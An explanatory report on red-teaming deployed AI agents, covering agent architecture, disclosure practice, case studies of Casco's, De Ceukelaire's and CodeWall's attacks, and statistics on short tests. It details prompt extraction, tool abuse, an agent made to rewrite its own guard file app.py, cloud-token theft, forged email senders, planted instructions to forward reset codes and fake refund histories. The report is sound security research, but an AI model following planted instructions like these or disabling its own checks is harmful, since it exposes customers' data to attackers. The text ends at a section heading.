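# Red-teaming live AI products: scope, time limits and disclosure to small companies

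## What is being tested, and who tests it?

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its flaws and get them fixed. The practice began in the military and spread to computer security, and AI developers now use it too. Much of their work happens inside laboratories, on models that the public cannot yet use. Other red-teaming targets live products, meaning chatbots and AI agents that companies have already put online and that customers are using during the test. An AI agent is a product in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions such as looking up a record or sending an email. The people who attack live products are often outsiders with little time, and in many cases nobody has asked them to do the test.

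### The parts of an agent product

A hypothetical company of five people sells a booking agent to small practices, such as those of physiotherapists and tutors, which connect their calendars to the service. To book an appointment, a client types a request on a chat page. The agent reads the practice's calendar, finds a free hour and emails a confirmation.

The client sees one chat window. Behind it sit six parts, and the company wrote only some of them.

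| Part | What it does | Who wrote it and who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Shows the chat window and passes on what the client types | The company wrote it; a cloud host serves it |
| Server | Receives each message, calls the model, runs the tools | The company wrote the program; the machine belongs to the cloud host |
| Model | Turns text into a reply or into a request for a tool | A model provider built it and runs it; the company pays for use |
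| System prompt | Gives the model its hidden instructions | The company wrote it |
| Tools | Look up a calendar, send an email | The company wrote the functions, which call outside calendar and mail services |
| Data stores | Hold accounts, calendar access keys and past conversations | The company designed them; the cloud host runs the database |

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names the model, the tools and the instructions as an agent's three core components. These are enough to build a first agent, but a tester also cares about the ordinary software around them. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) includes that software in its description of a healthcare assistant, which has a web application, a platform holding patient records, a program that sequences the tools, outside services, and a model that may belong to a third party.

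The system prompt does work that program code used to do. The server places it in front of every message a user sends. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) likens it to the core logic of a traditional program, with the model as a general-purpose engine that executes it. The booking agent's system prompt might fill a page with instructions to be polite, offer only free hours, never discuss other clients and use two particular tools. Users are not supposed to see it. NIST, the US standards institute, calls an attack that gets the model to reveal it *prompt extraction*. The attack is useful mainly because the prompt so often lists the tools.

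Suppose a client asks for Thursday afternoon. The server sends the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns a structured request to look up Thursday in a certain calendar. The server looks it up and adds the result to the conversation. The model then returns a second request, to send an email, and the server sends it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes this process in general as a loop that runs until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

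In that loop, "the model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, and this matters for nearly everything a tester does. The company's code runs the operation or, for some tools such as web search, the provider's servers do. The model may produce a request for any calendar, so the company's code must check whether this client is allowed to see it.

In its guidance for customers who build on its AI services, Microsoft generally makes whoever performs a task responsible for its security. Under this rule, the model provider must protect the model and filter harmful content, while the five people are responsible for their prompt, their tools and their customers' data. This division is less clear in practice, because the provider cannot foresee every product built on its model and the builder cannot look inside the model.

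### Bad answers and bad actions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes red-teaming a language model, which looks for a prompt that produces harmful text, from red-teaming an agent, which looks for a series of inputs that produces a harmful action. If the booking agent wrongly tells a client that the practice is open on Sunday, that client makes a wasted trip. But a client who gets the agent to open another practice's calendar exposes the names and appointment times of people who have never used this chat window.

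Tools differ in how much harm they can do. OpenAI distinguishes data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which change or send something. It advises builders to rate each tool by whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The booking agent has a data tool that reads a calendar and an action tool that sends confirmations. Together they can send a stranger's appointments to an address the attacker chooses, even though each looks harmless on its own.

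The usual way to bring this about is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The definition in NIST's *prompt injection* places the weakness in joining untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The server has to join them because the model needs both, but the model can't reliably tell which sentences carry authority. An attacker can type the text into the chat window or leave it somewhere the agent will read later, such as the notes field of a calendar invitation. In the second case, the victim may do nothing wrong. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, records a case of the second kind in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, where malicious text on a web page could act as a command to the browser.

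Some flaws in an agent product don't involve the model, such as a missing password check on the server. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. They add that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. The last point is encouraging for a company that rents its model and cannot retrain it.

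Their paper also shows how rarely testers cover both sides. It compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional ones. None of the conventional teams attacked an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported scanning systems or exploiting ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working testers do, but reporting habits alone can't easily explain such a complete gap. Anyone testing the booking agent needs to know how to attack both AI components and ordinary software.

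### The quarrel over the word

Specialists disagree about what "red-teaming" means. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it from a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, to American Cold War simulations. They think the AI industry has narrowed the idea. They argue that red teams should question a design before anyone builds it, and that looking for flaws in a finished model is too late and too narrow.

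Official definitions differ on what red-teaming is and who does it. NIST's entry for *red team* requires a group that is "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary, which excludes uninvited researchers. Its entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes structured testing, often in a controlled environment and with the developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as evaluation by third parties, so a company's own team would not qualify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, relays the objection that attacking a model through prompts is more like stress-testing software than red-teaming in the older sense.

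For a live product, most of this is a matter of terminology, but one criticism has practical consequences. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. It warned that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". A customer who hears that the booking agent has passed a red-team exercise learns very little without also knowing which parts the testers attacked, for how long, and what they were allowed to try.

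### Four ways in

A company can pay a security firm to run a penetration test on its product. The University at Albany (2019) defines this as a security test in which authorized evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's defences. The contract sets the scope, meaning which systems, accounts and data the testers may touch and which methods they may use. SecureLayer7, a firm that sells such tests, says the contract also indemnifies the tester. The results usually stay private. For example, PacketLabs tested the Breeze agents made by HubSpot, a business software company, but Staufer and colleagues found no public record of the method or the results.

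In a bug bounty, the company publishes rules, anyone may take part, and the company pays only people who report a valid flaw. Bounty hunters do it for the income and for a track record that helps them find work. The company saves on fees, but its staff must separate valid reports from duplicate and trivial ones, which could easily burden a staff of five. NCC Group, a security consultancy, says that a bounty cannot replace a penetration test, and SecureLayer7 says that auditors usually accept a penetration test report but mostly do not accept bounty results as equivalent. Both firms sell penetration tests, so they have a commercial interest in these claims.

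An open disclosure policy requires less of the company. The company states where to send reports and what testing it accepts. It promises no payment, but it may promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules (a safe harbour). Reports come from customers who happen to notice something odd, students, and researchers who would have looked for flaws anyway. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) includes a sample policy. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) advises organisations to consider rewarding or at least crediting people who report flaws, partly to build mutual respect.

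Other testers do uninvited research, starting without any word from the company. Academics do this because they want results they can publish, and a paper that compares many products needs access to all of them, including those whose makers would never answer an email. Security firms do it because finding a flaw in a well-known product is good advertising. A company that sells security testing ran the half-hour tests of agents from start-ups in the Y Combinator accelerator. Disclosures about large products can have commercial motives too. For the flaws in Comet, Staufer and colleagues cite write-ups by Brave, which makes a competing browser, and by LayerX, which sells browser security. These motives probably influence which products get attention and how much publicity the flaws receive, but they don't make the findings wrong, since other people can check whether a flaw is real.

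### The life of a finding

A finding that is handled well passes through five steps, however the tester became involved. For example, a researcher might open two trial accounts with the booking company, in the names of two made-up practices, and write a fictitious appointment into the second calendar.

1. **Test.** From the chat page of the first practice, the researcher tries to get the agent to read the calendar of the second.
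2. **Proof.** The agent returns the fictitious appointment. That one entry is the proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that the flaw is real, and it exposes nobody's data.
3. **Private report.** The researcher writes to the company, explains how to reproduce the result, and keeps quiet in public. This begins an embargo, the period between the private report and publication.
4. **Fix.** The company changes the calendar tool. From now on the server disregards whichever practice the model names and opens only the calendar that belongs to the page the client is using. The researcher tries again and fails.
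5. **Publication.** The researcher describes the flaw openly, so that other builders can look for it in their own products.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the company first and the public later. Many findings never complete this process. NCC Group observes that a finder may not even know which address to write to. Another obstacle is that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known remedy, as Sinha and colleagues point out. The imaginary flaw above was easy to fix because the missing check was ordinary code. But the booking company can't guarantee that the rented model will never follow planted text. It can only limit what the agent can do when that happens.

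### Why outsiders are needed

Outsiders would have less to do if companies tested their own agents and published the results. The *Index* gives the best available picture of how seldom prominent companies publish them. Staufer and colleagues collected 45 items of information on each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the items concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. They found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

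The safety information that companies publish tends to cover the underlying model rather than the agent built on it. Nearly all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the providers of those models publish long safety reports about them. Only four of the agents had such a report of their own. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lead author Leon Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model, although an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies also produce safety-critical behaviour.

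These figures cover only what companies have published, and a company may well test its product without releasing the results. The researchers read documents and explored some interfaces but did not attack any of the agents. They gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, but fewer than a quarter responded and only four made substantive comments. Of the 30 agents, 18 had a bug bounty or a disclosure programme, so inviting outside reports is considerably more common than publishing safety results.

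The booking company would not appear in the *Index*, which excludes agents built for a single domain. It includes only products that draw heavy public interest or come from a developer with a high market value or standing in the field. The *Index* notes that smaller agents may show different patterns. Five people with no security staff probably publish less than Microsoft does, but that is a guess the *Index* cannot confirm or refute. A physiotherapist deciding whether to connect a calendar can read everything the model's provider has published and still not know whether the booking company's server checks who is making a request.

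## What have testers found in live AI products in half an hour?

Testers have mostly found missing checks like the one at the booking company. In mid-April 2025, René Brandel looked for them in public AI products. Brandel runs Casco, a security-testing start-up that had just joined Y Combinator, which admits start-ups in batches. Sixteen AI agents from the spring 2025 batch were open to anyone on the internet. In *We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents*, Brandel (2025) reports breaking into seven of them. The results included leaked user data, code running on a company's server and control of databases.

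In *How we hacked YC Spring 2025 batch's AI agents*, a conference talk given soon afterwards, Brandel (2025) said that Casco ran the tests because it was about to announce itself inside Y Combinator and "wanted a splashy headline". By Brandel's account, the announcement became the second most upvoted launch post in Y Combinator's internal history.

### The routine

Brandel set a timer for thirty minutes per product and began each time by getting the agent to reveal its system prompt. In one case, an invented ethical dilemma was enough. Brandel then used the leaked prompts to find the agents' tools and the inputs each tool accepts. When a listener asked how to extract system prompts in general, Brandel pointed to techniques that security firms have already published.

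Brandel next sorted the tools by what they could do, especially whether they fetched data or ran code, and then looked at what each tool accepted without checking. A lookup tool may not verify that the person asking owns the record, and a tool that downloads a file may not verify that the address is safe.

Brandel also used the restrictions in the prompts as ideas for attacks. One prompt told the model to run code at most once per turn and not to show it to the user, so Brandel asked the agent to show the code and run it repeatedly. An attacker can infer from such an instruction what the developer was worried about, and asking for the opposite shows whether the server enforces the limit or only the prompt does.

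### Records for anyone who knew the number

One company's agent had a tool that fetched messages for any user ID it received. Brandel found a valid ID in the browser's address bar in the company's demonstration video. The tool returned that person's name, email address, documents and messages. (Two test accounts would have proved the same flaw without opening a stranger's record.) The record also contained chat and document IDs that other tools accepted, so a single lookup gave a way into much of the system.

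Security testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and it is much older than language models. The server checked that the login was valid (authentication) but not that this user was allowed to see this record (authorization). Developers sometimes rely on IDs being too long to guess, but IDs can leak, as the video shows.

The model should never fill in a parameter that determines whose data a tool can reach. The booking company made this fix, and Brandel recommends it. Many databases can enforce the same rule row by row. According to the conference organisers' written version of Brandel's talk, this protection fails if the agent connects through an administrator's account that bypasses the rules.

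A much larger company's product had the same weakness. The security firm Pen Test Partners found that Eurostar's customer chatbot did not verify chat IDs, among other flaws, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*.

### A guard that the agent could rewrite

A second company's agent wrote and ran small programs to carry out its users' requests. Agents that aren't meant for programming often work this way, for instance by writing a calculator to do a sum. The company had limited the tool to Python, blocked dangerous functions and restricted which files could run. But the agent could still read files and write Python files, which was all Brandel needed.

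Brandel had the agent list the files on its machine. One of them, app.py, contained the program that enforced all of these limits. Since the agent could write files, Brandel told it to rewrite app.py with the security checks blanked out. After that, the machine would run any code.

In the talk, Brandel describes a further step that isn't in the blog post. A program on a rented cloud machine can often query an internal address to learn which project it belongs to and get a token, a temporary key to other cloud services. The token from this machine gave Brandel's team access to BigQuery, Google's service for very large databases, where they could query all of the company's customer data.

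Three mistakes made this possible: the agent could edit its own guard, the machine could reach the cloud's internal services, and the token carried far more permissions than a code tool needs. Fixing any one of them would have blocked this route to the customer data. Brandel advises buying a sandbox, an enclosed environment for running untrusted code, rather than building one. That is sensible for a team of five, although the organisers caution in their version of the talk that a bought sandbox still needs a secure configuration. They also correct Brandel's reply to a questioner that containers, a common way to separate programs on one machine, are no isolation layer at all. Containers do isolate programs to some extent, but they share the core of the operating system, so a virtual machine is a stronger barrier for code that nobody has reviewed.

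### A tool that would call any address

The third company's agent created databases for its users from a template in a code repository. The tool it used accepted the repository's address as ordinary text, and an outsider could make the agent supply a different address. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact a place its owner never intended.

Brandel's blog post and talk describe different consequences. In the blog post, an attacker offers a doctored template, and the new database then contains a hidden rule that copies each new user's details into a table only the attacker can see. In the talk, the company's template was in a private repository, so the server sent its credentials with the request. Brandel's team pointed the tool at an address it controlled and received those credentials, which were enough to download the company's private code.

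A carelessly built tool could easily have had both problems, so the accounts don't contradict each other, but they do imply different repairs. In either case the company should set the address in its own code, or at least check it against a short list of permitted addresses. If credentials have also leaked, the company must replace them, because the old ones will still work after the tool is fixed.

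### Why capable developers made these mistakes

These teams could clearly build a secure web application, so Brandel was puzzled and asked several Y Combinator companies why they had built their agents this way. The answer was that developers thought of an agent as a service, because it runs on a server, and gave it a service's permissions.

For most programs on a server that is reasonable. Suppose the booking company runs a nightly program that emails reminders to all clients. It needs access to every calendar, and no outsider gives it instructions. The chat agent may run on the same machine, but it follows instructions from strangers. If it has the same access as the reminder program, then in effect so does every stranger who uses it.

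Brandel's rule is to treat an agent as a user. The agent should have the permissions of the person it is acting for, and the server should treat its requests as untrusted, like anything typed into a web form. The evidence for this diagnosis is only a few sentences about informal conversations, but the diagnosis fits all three cases. The first tool could read every user's records, the token in the second gave access to the whole customer database, and the third tool had the company's credentials.

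### How long the test took, and who can check it

Brandel writes in the blog post that each *vulnerability* took less than thirty minutes to exploit, but in the talk, thirty minutes is the limit for each *product*. If the limit applied to each product, the whole exercise took at most eight hours, and the nine agents that were not breached had each been attacked for up to half an hour. If the half hour covers only exploitation, finding each flaw took additional time, and nobody outside Casco knows how much effort went into the other nine. In the abstract for a repeat of the talk that October, Brandel wrote "All within 30 minutes each", which could mean either.

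According to the organisers' version of the talk, Brandel also gave no standard for what counted as compromising an agent. Brandel described only three of the seven cases. A batch from one accelerator is a narrow sample for judging what seven out of sixteen implies about agents in general.

Brandel writes that all the affected founders heard about the flaws and that the companies have since dealt with them. The third company's founders heard immediately and replied that they had already fixed the problem. Brandel didn't name any of the companies, which protects them but prevents outsiders from confirming the break-ins or the repairs. Neither the post nor the talk mentions Casco asking anyone's permission beforehand. Casco and its targets belonged to the same batch, so Brandel could message a founder more easily than most researchers could.

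The publicity does not seem to have hurt the company. Casco now has a staff of ten and sells autonomous security testing to more than a hundred companies, according to its own Y Combinator profile, *Casco*.

### Customer-service agents, over a few weekends

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty platform Intigriti, spent longer attacking a single type of product, the AI agents that answer customers' messages. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) summarises a talk about these attacks at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference. The work earned over $50,000 in bounties "in just a few weekends", without automated scanners.

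Many of the attacks exploit how an agent identifies the person it is talking to. Some agents that answer email can look up or change the sender's account, and they identify the sender from a line in the message that anyone can forge. In some cases De Ceukelaire forged a customer's address, copied in a second address, and received the agent's reply with the customer's data in it. Companies can check whether an email comes from the address it shows. Even then, the mail system and the agent may read different sender fields in the same message, so the mail system approves the attacker's address and the agent opens the victim's account. This is close to Brandel's first case, with an email address in place of the user ID. The natural fix is similar too. The agent should open only the account that the server has verified, and should require a login before it does anything private.

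Passcodes gave limited protection. One agent emailed a code to the account's owner before it would change a phone number. It allowed three guesses at the code, but counted them separately for each spelling of the email address. Mail standards allow several spellings that reach the same inbox, so each new spelling gave three more guesses. Automated phone lines could be weaker still, since a caller who runs out of guesses can hang up and call again. In one documented case, testers took over an account by repeatedly guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number until they got them right.

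A slower attack uses the support inbox. The attacker writes to the agent with an instruction about the next message from an outside service where the company has an account, then requests a password reset from that service. When the genuine reset code arrives, an agent that remembers the instruction passes the code to the attacker. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire use the social network X as their example and do not name a company that lost an account this way. They also describe a variant that uses invisible text in an email to attack the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome's vulnerability programme marked the report of this variant "Won't Fix".

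Other attacks plant false information where the agent will find it. Some companies index their whole website so that the agent can quote from it, but the indexing program does not always distinguish official policy from comments on the customer forum. The agent can then present a forum comment about a nonexistent discount code to other customers as official information.

Putting an employee between the AI agent and a sensitive action doesn't necessarily help, because an attacker can deceive the employee too. An email can contain both a display version and a plain-text version, so the employee sees a routine request while the agent reads something else. In another example, the attacker writes a fake earlier exchange in which support staff approved a $4,200 refund. The support software displays it as real history, and the agent goes ahead with the refund.

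Companies normally pay a bounty only after confirming the report, so the bounties are some evidence that the reported flaws were real. Casco's test lacks such evidence. But the published account of the bounties gives only the total paid, not the amount for each type of attack or the number of products De Ceukelaire tried without success.

Small companies often install a ready-made chatbot plug-in, so a flaw in one may also affect many businesses. *Wild Chatbots*, by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, studied 20 of these plug-ins and found serious vulnerabilities in eight, which more than 1,500 websites use.

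### Agents that attack on their own

By 2026, AI agents were carrying out some of the fastest reported tests. In the most widely reported one, the London start-up CodeWall had its agent attack Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started on 28 February with a domain name and no password, and within two hours it could read and write the entire production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the model usage cost $20.

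The agent got in through a software flaw rather than through prompts. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts requests from other programs, and 22 of them required no login. One of the 22 copied part of each request straight into a database command, so an attacker could insert their own commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the oldest in web software, but here it was in an unusual place that scanners had missed. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts as accessible. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and an attacker could have rewritten them to change the advice that consultants received.

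CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey told The Stack that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized person had accessed client data.

These two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A critical commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), separates what an attacker could have reached, what the attacker opened and what the attacker took away. CodeWall's large numbers refer to what it could have reached, while McKinsey's denial concerns what was opened. The denial also covers only client data, whereas CodeWall says the live data it received included an employee's identifier. An AI-generated entry in the incident monitor behind the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) soon blurred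 the distinction by describing the accessible messages as "unauthorized access to 46.5 million employee chat messages", and the monitor logged the test itself as an AI incident.

The commentary calls the vulnerability credible but the two-hour timeframe doubtful, because this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly and CodeWall published few technical details. The description of the agent as "autonomous" also needs some qualification. CodeWall writes that the agent suggested McKinsey as a target, but Price told The Stack that this followed a prompt asking a model for high-profile organisations with public disclosure guidelines, so a person had set the criteria.

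CodeWall then turned to McKinsey's two main rivals. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that the agent found an endpoint at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that ran any database command it received, without requiring a login. The endpoint gave access to employment records on hundreds of millions of people, and the agent had permission to alter them. BCG declined to comment for the post. At Bain, the agent found a username and password in code that the Pyxis website sent to every visitor. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports that the login led to a second flaw, which exposed 9,989 conversations with the platform's chatbot. According to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*, Bain disputed CodeWall's description of the scope and said that Pyxis runs separately from Bain's core client systems.

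The test closest to Casco's had a start-up as its target. Jack & Jill, a London company, runs one voice agent for job seekers and another for employers. CodeWall's *AI vs AI* describes four small bugs that were fairly harmless separately:

- A tool for reading job adverts would also fetch the company's internal pages, including the settings of its login system.
- Those settings showed that a test mode was still on, which let anyone log in under an invented email address.
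- The page that made someone a company administrator did not check whether the person had come in as an employer.
- The server assigned people to a company by the ending of their email address, without checking that the address was theirs.

Together, the four flaws let an outsider become an administrator of any company on the platform, which CodeWall's agent demonstrated on CodeWall's own account. The agent also tried for 28 rounds to extract the instructions of the job seekers' voice agent, speaking in a synthetic voice and at one point posing as Donald Trump. The voice agent made up a friendship with a fictitious journalist but did not reveal its instructions. A tester who attacked only the model would have missed the four flaws and reported that the product held up well.

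CodeWall's timelines, all from 2026, show how much the speed depends on where one starts and stops the clock.

| Product | Speed that CodeWall reports | From first probe to private report | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's Lilli | Two hours to full database access | 28 February to 1 March | Open endpoints closed on 2 March |
| Jack & Jill | Under an hour to chain four bugs | 28 February to 5 March | Within an hour of the report |
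| BCG's X Portal | None given | Same day, 12 March | 14 March |
| Bain's Pyxis | 18 minutes to a first login | 12 to 17 March | Password changed on 18 March, the rest fixed by 19 March |

The times reported for Jack & Jill are the hardest to reconcile. According to the post, the agent completed its takeover within an hour, but the post's timeline dates the start of the assessment to 28 February and the confirmation of the takeover to 5 March. Perhaps the hour counts only the agent's working time. A similar dispute arose in October 2026 over a break-in at Anthropic, which involved its business software rather than an AI product. The start-up Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours, but Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent days failing to get into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

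Like Casco, CodeWall stood to gain from publicity. It launched commercially in October 2026 with $4 million in funding, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the three consulting firms as demonstrations of the product.

Human testers can still do this work without an attacking agent. After the McKinsey story broke, Rehme, Piontek and Marx of the consultancy Security Research Labs examined a large company's public AI assistant by hand, as they describe in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*. One malformed request produced an error page meant only for developers, which contained the administrator's password. With it they could read every conversation and change the assistant's configuration. They also found live login tokens for the company's staff directory, which held millions of accounts. The company has since fixed the flaws.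 The researchers do not say how long the work took, but they judge that each step required "essentially no skill".

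## How much does a short test prove?

A successful break-in proves that the tested product has a flaw. If a tester gets the booking agent to open another practice's calendar, the calendar tool lacks a check, and no statistics are needed to show it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of red-teaming as a type of "existence proof". A half-hour test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the product may be sound or the tester may have run out of time.

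### What a quiet half hour is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of products like the booking agent have a serious flaw, and that a half-hour test finds it in 70% of those. Of 100 such products, 60 have a flaw, and the tester finds it in 42. Of the other 58, 40 are sound and 18 have a flaw that the tester missed. A half-hour test that finds nothing therefore lowers the probability of a serious flaw from 60% to 18/58, or about 31%.

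These assumptions predict that 42% of products will break, which is close to the result of the Casco test, where Brandel broke 7 of 16, or 44%. Very different assumptions fit that result just as well. Each row of this table lists a set of assumptions that predicts 44%.

| Products with a flaw (assumed) | Chance that half an hour finds it | Survivors that still have a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 11% |
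| 60% | 73% | 29% |
| 90% | 49% | 82% |

So the nine surviving companies can't use the number of break-ins alone to judge how safe they are. They also need to know how often the tester succeeds against products known to have a flaw. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calls for this kind of check, a positive control, in tests of models. To do the same for an agent product, several testers could each spend half an hour on a private copy of the booking agent with a known flaw put back in.

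Kaur also gives the general rule. Let q₁ be the chance that a test reports a break when the product is flawed, and q₀ the chance that it does so when the product is sound. A test that reports no break multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In the example above, q₁ is 0.7 and q₀ is zero, so odds of 60 to 40 fall to 18 to 40. If q₀ is nearly as high as q₁, a report of no break is weak evidence that the product is sound. This could easily happen if a tester counts every leaked system prompt as a break, since sound products leak their prompts too.

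Counting each message as an independent trial makes a test with no successful attacks look more conclusive than it is. If a tester sends 100 messages and none gets through, this method puts the success rate below 3% with 95% confidence. But the messages aren't independent, because a skilled tester bases each one on the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and one failed trial rules out only success rates above 95% with the same confidence.

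A second trial requires a new tester who hasn't seen the first tester's notes. If the second tester also has a 70% chance of finding a flaw, another half hour without finding one lowers the 31% to 12%. That assumes the two testers' failures are unrelated, which is optimistic, because both are likely to miss a well-hidden flaw.

### Seven out of sixteen

Sixteen products is a small sample for estimating a rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, includes every underlying rate p that satisfies |7/16 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/16). For 7 of 16, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 67%. The result is therefore compatible with such a test breaking anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds of comparable agents.

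Even this overstates what the test proves, because the formula treats the sixteen products as independent random draws from a larger population, when they all came from one Y Combinator batch. Companies in a batch are about the same age, hear the same advice and probably use many of the same components, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The usual correction, which Kaur applies to families of similar prompts, divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If all sixteen products form one cluster with an assumed correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as six independent products.

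The interval also doesn't account for differences between testers. The result reflects one person's methods, and somebody else might have broken different products, or more of them. A test of live products excludes companies that had not launched yet or that show their agent only to paying customers. We can't tell from these data whether their agents are weaker or stronger.

### What more time would buy

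The simplest forecast assumes that all products are equally easy to break and that the tester has the same chance of success in every minute. Nine-sixteenths of the products survive the first half hour, nine-sixteenths of those survive the second, and so on. After t minutes the tester has broken a share of 1 − (9/16)^(t/30), which is 44% after half an hour, 68% after one hour and 90% after two.

That is too pessimistic about the products, because the weak ones break first and the ones left are harder to break than average. Some may have no flaw. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out how unequal difficulty slows an attacker down. It studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In its formula, the share of targets still unbroken after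 N tries equals the share unbroken after n tries multiplied by (n/N)^α. The exponent α is small when many targets almost never break.

If α is 0.4, a value Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, each doubling of effort breaks only about a quarter of the remaining targets. The table below applies the formula to minutes instead of tries. It is only an illustration, because the formula approximates the results of automated attempts and nobody has measured α for agent products.

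| Assumption | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products are equally breakable | 44% | 68% | 90% |
| 40% are sound, the rest equally breakable | 42% | 55% | 60% |
| Difficulty varies widely (α = 0.4) | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The formula works well for jailbreaks, at least. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler method missed by twelve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fits similar curves to jailbreak data from several developers' models, although the small model Llama 3 8B does not follow the pattern.

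The best direct evidence on how findings grow with human effort comes from ordinary network security. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals to attack a large university's live computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. Each was asked to work for at least ten hours, and they kept finding flaws throughout. Every participant found at least one flaw that gave administrator-level or system-level access. Together they found 49 distinct flaws, but individuals found between 3 and 13, so even the most productive found only about a quarter of the total. Most participants found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

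Ten hours was therefore enough to prove that the network could be broken into, but far too little for one person to find every way in. There is much less to find in a five-person company's agent than in a university network, so the numbers don't carry over. But the differences among testers suggest that adding a second person may help more than giving the first person extra hours. Time spent actively typing did not correlate with success.

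The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed its own experts as they attacked models themselves. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests about biological misuse on one model, and over seven hours on another released six months later. A half-hour test would have found the first jailbreak but missed the second.

The result of a short test depends on what the testers target as well as how long they have. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reports that one model withstood attacks on biological topics for around five hours but gave way on other harmful topics in around 10 minutes. Davies calls time-to-break a "pretty rough metric".

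### Cheaper testers

AI testers make longer tests more affordable. Lin and colleagues also ran their own AI tester, ARTEMIS, on the university network. Its better configuration placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. At those rates, testing sixteen products for ten hours each would cost $2,880 with the AI tester and $9,600 with professionals. The models behind ARTEMIS date from 2025, and CodeWall's break-ins in early 2026 suggest the price of a competent attack has fallen further.

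Checking the results uses up part of that saving. In the ten hours that Lin and colleagues scored, 82% of the findings from the better ARTEMIS configuration were valid, compared with 55% from the other, while eight of the ten human testers submitted no invalid findings. Some AI testers also stop long before their time is up, as OpenAI's Codex did in under 20 minutes. A report that a product survived "a ten-hour AI test" would be badly misleading if the tester had stopped after 20 minutes.

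Automation isn't always quicker, either. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports median solving times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation across a set of AI security challenges. On one challenge, however, automation took 82 minutes and people took 167. These times cover only successful attempts, and people had more reason to automate when a challenge was too hard to solve by hand, so the manual median probably reflects easier challenges than the automated one.

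### What the time limit is for

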